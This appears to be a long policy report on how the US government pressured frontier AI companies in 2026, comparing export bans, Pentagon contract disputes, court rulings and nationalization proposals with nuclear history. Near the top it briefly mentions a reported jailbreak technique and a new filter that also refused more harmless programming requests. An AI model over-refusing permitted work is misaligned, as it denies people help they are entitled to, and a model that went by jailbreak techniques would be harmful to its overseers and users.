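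Anthropic committed to giving officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to supplying staff and computing power for the government's tests. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what technical finding had justified the ban.

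Kessler told the House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. BIS sends ordinary licence applications to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. The commerce secretary therefore needed less consultation to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users than BIS needs to license an ordinary export.

### A finished framework that nobody published

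The agencies finished the voluntary testing framework by the August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House also kept the framework itself private, although it was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

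According to leaked details in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the framework would exempt cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that most developers of such models had not had a chance to see the draft, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for its publication. The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

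It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and attackers might learn something from them, but these reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected in October that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It also found no stated criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposed having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers.

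### The task force and the rival bills

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026). It has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House saw AI as a security matter, but the task force was set up to write a report and has no control over any laboratory. The government's first wartime uranium committee, in 1939, had little more control.

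In early November, the president told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Members of Congress disagreed over how much power to give the government and how tightly to limit that power. Two days before the June directive, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require testers to have a licence, and it would override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on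 state laws. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Anthropic may have given the courts this role because of its experience in June. A secretary who had to prove imminent catastrophe to a judge could not have acted on a Friday afternoon without giving a reason. But the rule might also delay action too long when the danger is real, since a company can release a model to millions of people within hours. Congress had enacted neither bill by early December.

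### Was there a licence in practice?

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in his administration, concluded that it created a de facto licensing regime. After the directive, he went further, arguing in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that every frontier company now needed "an explicit green light from the government". He compared the episode to a country with no drug regulator, where officials insist that showing them a new drug before release is voluntary. One company skips that step, a few patients are hospitalized with non-fatal side effects, and the government bans the drug indefinitely.

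| | Executive Order 14409 | June 12 directive | Licence under the 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Nobody | Anthropic, to serve foreigners with two models | Anyone using atomic energy commercially |
| Test | A classified threshold | None stated | A report on likely effects, then 90 days before Congress |
| Penalty | None | Criminal and civil penalties | Up to two years in prison for use without a licence |
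| Duration | No end date | 18 days | Eight years, until the 1954 Act |

The order's text contradicts his position, and so do officials' statements before June. Sacks had praised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 widely and had accused Anthropic of raising a false alarm about Mythos. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it was free to launch Fable 5, and it did so without formal approval. In July, Kessler said that the June order was the current framework and that he did not equate more regulation with more national security.

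Kessler also supplied the best evidence for Ball's view. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path. Companies seem to have understood this. On June 26, according to Mayer Brown, another developer released its new models to a small group first, at the government's request, and gave officials the members' names. On June 30, although the licence requirement was gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

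Ball's account seems right for the period after June 12, and for the few companies whose models have the strongest cyber abilities. It is less convincing for the ten days before, when the order contained no threat and no company had suffered for ignoring it. Hyperdimensional also gives an explanation that makes "licensing" a partly inaccurate word. Ball thought Anthropic was in danger because the administration saw it as a political enemy after several quarrels, including one with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. If that is why Lutnick acted, a company on better terms with the White House might have had little to fear from the same jailbreak.

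A real licence also protects its holder, which is its main benefit to a company. A power company with a reactor licence knows what it must do to keep the licence and can appeal if the regulator revokes it. An AI company that showed its model to the NSA for 30 days would bear the main burden of a licensing system without that protection, because Commerce could still send it a letter the next week.

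The outcome fits the forecast of soft nationalization better than the other two. Its proponents had listed vetting customers and staff among the government's levers, and for a few weeks the government vetted both while Anthropic stayed privately owned. Ordinary regulation fits badly, since licences and emergency powers were listed in that forecast as evidence against it. But the government then gave up its most binding lever, and one episode is not enough to confirm the soft nationalization forecast of steadily tightening control.

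### The scores on markers 2, 5 and 7

The episode is a weak partial match for automatic secrecy of research (marker 2). The government classified its own benchmark and thresholds. It may also classify what it learns about a company's model, and the order lets it share those findings with developers only "as appropriate". For two weeks it also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from a model that some of them had presumably helped to build. But no AI research became secret by law, and Anthropic could still publish anything about how it trained the model.

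The US response partly matches marker 5, a licence before private activity, and does so much more clearly than anything before April 2026. For 18 days, foreign access to two models legally required a licence, but this requirement began only after the models had been released. From then on, the leading developers seem to have needed the government's approval in practice for their most capable cyber models. Nobody needed permission to train a model, the stage at which nuclear-style licensing would have started.

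Denial even to allies (marker 7) is a partial match, though it briefly came close to a full one. From June 12 the ban applied to the British and Canadians just as it did to the Chinese, and when Lutnick relaxed it, he let American organizations back in first. Just Security reports that Ball found this baffling because the administration was loosening its controls on chip sales to China. But allies could still use older Claude models and GPT-5.5, and they regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. The delay lasted less than three weeks and affected two models, whereas Britain waited years for the United States to resume nuclear cooperation after the 1946 Act.

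## Frontier AI firms as defence contractors

While the Commerce Department was deciding who could use Anthropic's newest models, the Defense Department was trying to remove the company from military systems and buying AI from its competitors. A government can buy from companies and still exercise nuclear-style control. Michael Kuiken pointed out that the Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry. Those contracts differed from ordinary purchases in who owned the plants, whether the company could sell to anyone else, and what the company kept when the work ended.

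### One dollar for Hanford

During the Second World War, the US Army owned its nuclear plants and hired companies and universities to run them. The Atomic Energy Commission kept this arrangement when it took over in 1947. Officials called such plants "government-owned, contractor-operated". The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

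DuPont's own account from September 1943, the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, shows that the company was very reluctant to take the job. It thought the process might fail in several ways and described the possibility of a catastrophic accident. DuPont agreed on condition that the government took responsibility for the unusual hazards, and President Roosevelt initialled a letter approving this. The company worked without profit, and the government covered its losses. The contract included a fee of one dollar "for purely legal reasons", according to the account reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*.

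General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946. Four years later DuPont agreed to build a plant for hydrogen bomb materials, again for a dollar. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government would pay all costs, including salaries, and that DuPont would hand over every patent and discovery from the project. Inventors who had patented their work before the project also had trouble. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes a long dispute between Enrico Fermi and US officials over royalties for a method of slowing neutrons that Fermi's group had developed in Rome in the 1930s.

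In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act extended protection against accident liability to the new private nuclear industry. It promised up to $500 million of government money per accident, on top of private insurance, and limited what victims could claim beyond that. It covered the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors as well as licensed power companies.

Nuclear contractors were free to leave the field, but they could not work in it independently. DuPont could turn down nuclear work and still have a large business in nylon and paint, but it could not keep the plutonium it made, sell it to another customer, or use the patents to start a business of its own.

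### Up to $200 million each

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, or about $100 million a year at most. In February 2026 the company reported revenue running at about $14 billion a year, which would make the Pentagon's share about 0.7% at most. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, an agreement of the same size and length would be about 0.03%. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government. The AI agreements were far too small to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed, which Aschenbrenner had suggested the government project he predicted might look like.

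The US military relied on Claude more than one would expect from the sums involved. US defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Other companies then got access to classified systems. xAI and OpenAI reached agreements in February 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they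 allowed all "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) also asked why the list included Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's agreement with the military allowed many uses of Claude, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude.

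In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a clause requiring only that uses be lawful would offer little protection against them.

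The government held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. As an example of the problem, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled the company saying at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026) defended the government on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

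Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, he called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

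### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, both military suppliers, from renting Anthropic the computers it ran on.

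Formal supply-chain risk designations, which bar a supplier from certain government work on security grounds, followed on March 3. Hegseth signed them under two laws, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

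Agencies acted quickly, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which Biden had chosen to test models for nuclear dangers, ordered Anthropic to stop work. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company about the measures. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, many times what the Pentagon agreement could have paid. The government's leverage therefore came mainly from its influence over Anthropic's other customers.

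### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in California over the first designation and the wider bans, and in the federal appeals court in Washington over the second designation. It had to bring two cases because Congress had given the appeals court sole authority to hear challenges under the law used for the second designation.

Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation and the bans in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The law behind the first designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The law also did not allow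 Hegseth to order every military contractor to boycott Anthropic.

The government's explanation had changed during the case. It first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access or change a model once the military had installed it, the government argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. She emphasized that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

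The appeals court ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not use an old one forever. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant. They also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

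Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract, because it lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling made the rules more uncertain for contractors in general.

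Henderson's reading seems better, because many software licences limit what customers may do, and the majority's reading could make any such limit look like a security threat. The motive is less clear. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years while the Pentagon praised its products and cleared it for secret work, which supports the majority's view that the refusal caused the break. But a company that refused would normally have lost only the contract, and Michael's complaints about the press and Hegseth's attempt at a boycott suggest that the publicity made the punishment much harsher.

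On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote. Until it does, the second designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans.

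### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's announcement. Claude was still in military systems because of the phase-out period. The military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

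One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cited press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His claim not to know is plausible, because Anthropic could not see how the military used the model. For the same reason, the company could not have known whether the Pentagon was respecting Anthropic's two limits.

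There is no public evidence on whether Claude chose the school as a target. It is also unclear how carefully officers checked Maven's output. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon whether it used AI at any stage of target selection and how it checked the results.

According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had earlier raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

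In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict" and thought the financial risk to one company was relatively contained.

### Trump's memorandum on military AI

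On June 5, a week before the export directive against Anthropic, Trump signed a memorandum that made much of the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

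Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted contrary to the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers companies working as subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's termination clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, although the memorandum never mentions Anthropic or explicitly forbids such limits. This is the natural reading so soon after the dispute. But Lin found that Anthropic had no way to shut down an installed model, so on a narrower reading the company already complied with the rule against disabling a system, and the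 rule would affect it mainly when it supplied a new version.

Trump also told agencies to buy from several suppliers and adopt new models quickly, to avoid depending on any one company. He asked officials to plan secure government computing facilities and allowed agencies to build their own AI where commercial products were unsuitable. Companies could choose to get help protecting their models from theft and vetting staff, whereas vetting was compulsory for the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors.

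The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not address Anthropic's objection about lawful surveillance. Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticized the new memorandum for not replacing that framework. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change, since both memorandums make human commanders accountable. He asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

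### Control by contract, or a minor customer?

| | Atomic Energy Commission contractor | Frontier AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and product | The government owned both | The company and its cloud suppliers own the computers; the company owns the model weights |
| Inventions | The government got the patents | The company keeps its research and uses it in other products |
| Other customers | None for bomb materials | Businesses, consumers and other governments |
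| Dependence | The company depended on the government for materials, plants and permission | The government depends on a few companies for the best models |
| Refusal | The company could leave but could not continue the work privately | The company can continue privately but may face a designation |

Some evidence suggests that the government gained control through its contracts. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the memorandum's terms as a way of "manufacturing leverage" over companies that the government can't replace. Eight companies accepted the "lawful operational use" standard after watching the government try to cut a competitor off from much of its market, so their agreement may not have been entirely free. Proponents of soft nationalization had predicted this kind of gradual pressure without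 a change of ownership.

The opposite view is that the government was an angry but minor customer. The Pentagon paid too little to influence what the laboratories built, and its contracts gave it no known power over what they trained, published or sold to others. Anthropic kept its two limits, released stronger models and continued to work with other parts of the government. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Claude Mythos within two months of the designation. Nguyen himself calls the United States a customer of a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

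The second view is more accurate about the companies as a whole, and the first is more accurate about the military's own use of their models. The Pentagon obtained the terms it wanted from every major supplier except Anthropic, and it could replace Anthropic for most purposes because the others' models were nearly as good. This competition strengthened the government's position in each negotiation, but it also meant that the government did not need to take over a laboratory to get a capable model. The Army had no such choice of suppliers for plutonium in 1943, because nobody was selling it.

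### The score on marker 4

Marker 4, private firms only as contractors, is a partial match. Frontier developers chose their own customers and did little of their business with the military, so their position was far from DuPont's at Hanford. But Anthropic could not refuse the Pentagon's terms without a penalty beyond losing the contract. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the judges in May that a government unhappy with a product can simply not buy it. If the full appeals court agrees with Anthropic, the score will fall to almost no match.

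## Why no government nationalized a frontier AI laboratory

By early December 2026, no government had taken ownership of a leading AI laboratory. The supply-chain designation and the June export ban hurt Anthropic, but neither changed who owned its shares or its model weights. China's leading developers were also companies. Some governments founded laboratories, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which released its first Falcon language models in 2023. These government laboratories trailed the best private ones.

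### The Genesis Mission and public computing

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Energy Department to link the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories and to train AI models on them for scientific work, such as fusion research. Some of those laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, date from the Manhattan Project.

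The Genesis Mission otherwise had little in common with the Manhattan Project. The government owned what the Manhattan Project produced, whereas under the Genesis Mission companies kept the strongest general-purpose models. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed cooperation agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. It also announced a little over $320 million in funding. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

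The government's own computers were also small by industry standards. El Capitan, which the department uses for nuclear weapons research, became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024. Its 44,544 AMD processors can each perform about 980 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a total of roughly 4.4 × 10^19. That is less than half the level above which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a cluster. In October 2025 the department announced a much larger machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but it planned to build the machine with Nvidia and Oracle and use it for scientific research.

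The department also offered companies land for data centres at four federal sites, including Savannah River, where DuPont had run a government-owned plant that made materials for hydrogen bombs. This time the government would own only the land, and a company would own the data centre.

### Shares in Intel, and perhaps in OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it already owed the company. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Fortune (2026) cites a contested estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration had stakes in 20 private companies. The count includes "golden shares", which give their holder special powers. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel lets it veto some plant closures, which is more control than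 it has over Intel.

Officials then discussed similar stakes in AI laboratories. Sam Altman had pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reports that by July 2026, OpenAI was in early talks about a plan for each leading American AI company to put 5% of its shares into a public fund. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion. The plan was modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents an annual dividend. It would probably have needed an act of Congress, and Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for it existed.

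Trump said people would like AI better if they shared in its success. A 5% stake held for dividends would give a government little say over what a laboratory trains or who can use it, so even a completed deal would have provided far less control than the US government's ownership of nuclear technology did in 1946.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing created five classes of stock, only one of which was for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization among the company's political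 risks. But the filing left control in private hands, only months after the government had shut down access to two of Anthropic's models.

### Private money, civilian customers and mobile staff

One explanation is that private companies were already ahead and that frontier AI, unlike plutonium production in 1942, had plenty of private money. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and a funding round in March had valued OpenAI at $852 billion. This explains why the US government didn't build its own laboratory, but not why it didn't take one over. The American railways were also private, and much larger than anything the government ran, but President Woodrow Wilson took them over in December 1917 because wartime traffic had nearly paralysed them.

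Governments can own a technology that has many civilian uses, as AI does. The US Post Office took control of the telephone network in 1918 and ran it for a year, and European governments owned telephone and electricity companies for much of the twentieth century. In those cases, everyone's need for the service was an argument for public ownership. Civilian use probably protected AI companies indirectly, because it made them expensive to buy and would have made a takeover very disruptive for their customers.

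A government might also fear that the researchers would leave. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. A state that lost a laboratory's staff would keep the model weights, but competitors would soon build better models. Yet many Manhattan Project scientists went back to universities after the war, and the government kept Los Alamos running with staff employed by the University of California. A nationalized AI laboratory could also employ its staff through a contractor, so the risk of losing them is more a reason to use a contractor than to avoid ownership.

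### What the law allowed

In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) writes that the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property but does not otherwise limit what the government can take. Anthropic's target valuation was $1.4 trillion, about a fifth of annual federal spending.

A president acting without Congress would face a further obstacle. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to seize them without authority from Congress.

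The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, would not have solved this problem. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the Act clearly lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. It also lets the president allocate goods and services and make companies accept contracts, but this power is largely untested. Rozenshtein thought the power's broad wording arguably favoured the government if Hegseth only wanted Claude without the contractual limits. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product.

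All these powers concern what a company supplies, and none lets the government take over the company. The original 1950 Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The best counterexample is the older Selective Service Act of 1948, which still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. However, it was written for "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that an AI model is either.

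Porcaro suggests a cheaper way to take control of Anthropic. If a company has only ordinary shares, a government can control it by buying 51% of them. At Anthropic, 51% of the economic value would cost about $714 billion and still leave the founders and the trust in charge, because their control depends on two special shares with no claim to the company's profits. A government that seized only those two shares might owe far less than $1.4 trillion, though Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks judges might be sceptical.

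Under the plan, the government could also soon lose the votes it had seized, because the founders' voting control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's share would still let it choose most of the board.

Existing law therefore made a sudden seizure by the president risky, but Congress could have removed most of the obstacles. In 1943 it passed a law that let the president seize war plants threatened by strikes. The legal obstacles don't explain why Congress passed nothing similar for AI.

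### No emergency, and cheaper tools

Unlike in 1942, the United States was not fighting for its survival between 2020 and 2026, even during the war with Iran. But a government takeover does not require a world war. In September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, the government took a 79.9% stake in the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion loan.

That case is also evidence that officials' views did not settle the matter, since the Bush administration favoured free markets. The Trump administration was less opposed to government ownership than its language about regulation suggested. Its former AI czar, David Sacks, warned against nationalization, but on the same day Trump spoke favourably of a public "partnership" with the companies.

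A better explanation is that officials had easier ways to control AI companies. They could stop the release of a model with a letter. NBC Palm Springs reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon bought from its competitors and, according to Fortune (2026), had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude by mid-June. Owning Anthropic would have given the government little additional power and made it responsible for the company's costs.

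But these measures did not address the theft of model weights, which Aschenbrenner considered the most urgent danger, because no federal rule required laboratories to protect the weights to a military standard. If officials had considered theft as urgent as he did, they would have found these measures inadequate.

### Which of these were absent in the 1940s?

| Explanation | Frontier AI, 2020–2026 | Atomic energy, 1942–1946 |
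|---|---|---|
| Private firms ahead and well funded | Yes | No |
| Many civilian uses | Yes, already on sale | Expected, but years away |
| Staff could leave | Yes | Yes, especially after the war |
| Law made seizure hard | Yes, without a new act of Congress | Hardly, because the state already owned the plants |
| No war of survival | Yes | Only after August 1945 |
| Officials opposed ownership | Some did | Few did |
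| Cheaper levers were enough | Mostly | No, because there was no industry to regulate |

Most of these conditions were absent in the 1940s, so comparing AI with the bomb can't show which of them mattered most. Other American takeovers are more useful comparisons. The government took over the railways in 1917 when they were jammed, the steel mills in 1952 when they were about to stop production, and AIG in 2008 when it was about to fail. In each case, private owners could no longer supply something the government thought the country urgently needed, and in 1942 no private owner had ever supplied plutonium.

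The main reason no government nationalized a frontier AI laboratory is probably that laboratories kept releasing better models, and when one refused to supply the military on the military's terms, others agreed. The risk of nationalization would therefore be greatest if a laboratory went bankrupt, or if only one company had a model the military could not do without.

### The argument over public ownership

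In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the central question about AI was who would own and control it. His bill would use a tax paid in stock to put half of each big AI company into a sovereign wealth fund. The government could then block decisions that might harm Americans, which makes his plan much closer to nationalization than Altman's.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs could not be trusted to hold and pointing out that outsiders cannot check what happens inside the laboratories. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing" and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. This is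 the least practical version of nationalization, because the Constitution requires compensation and the Act's powers are limited. His point about secrecy is more persuasive, but mandatory inspections would also address it.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) proposed nationalizing the companies only if investors rejected them. Their version of the proposal fits the history of American takeovers best, and it would cost much less than buying a successful company.

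In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argued against government equity stakes as well as full ownership. He wrote that markets discover what works by letting companies compete, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He preferred broad taxes and general regulations. Michael Bloomberg, the media owner and former New York mayor, objected that a government with shares would become an investor as well as a regulator (Fortune, 2026). The chip trade supports his concern, because the government takes 25% of H200 sales to China and also decides whether to license them.

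Some socialists also opposed nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued that AI is designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that changing who owns it would not alter this.

Sacks blamed the laboratories for the popularity of Sanders's bill because he thought Altman and Amodei had frightened the public with predictions of mass job losses. He said he could "almost support" the bill as a "stupidity tax", but he opposed it because he feared that a government AI could monitor Americans and enforce political conformity. Altman himself had said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

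Sacks is probably right that the warnings encouraged calls for public ownership. Thierer notes that such calls followed the release of ChatGPT and grew again after Anthropic announced Mythos. But if the warnings are true, the companies' silence would have been worse, and the British tests of Mythos showed that at least some of the danger was real.

### How the soft nationalization forecast did

The thirteen families of levers in the soft nationalization forecast had the following status in early December 2026, counting only federal measures.

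| Lever | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of operations | Compulsory reports in 2024 | Ended in January 2025 |
| Management of operations | Nothing | Unused |
| Joint projects | Genesis Mission, Pentagon agreements | By agreement |
| Limits on large-scale research | Nothing | Unused |
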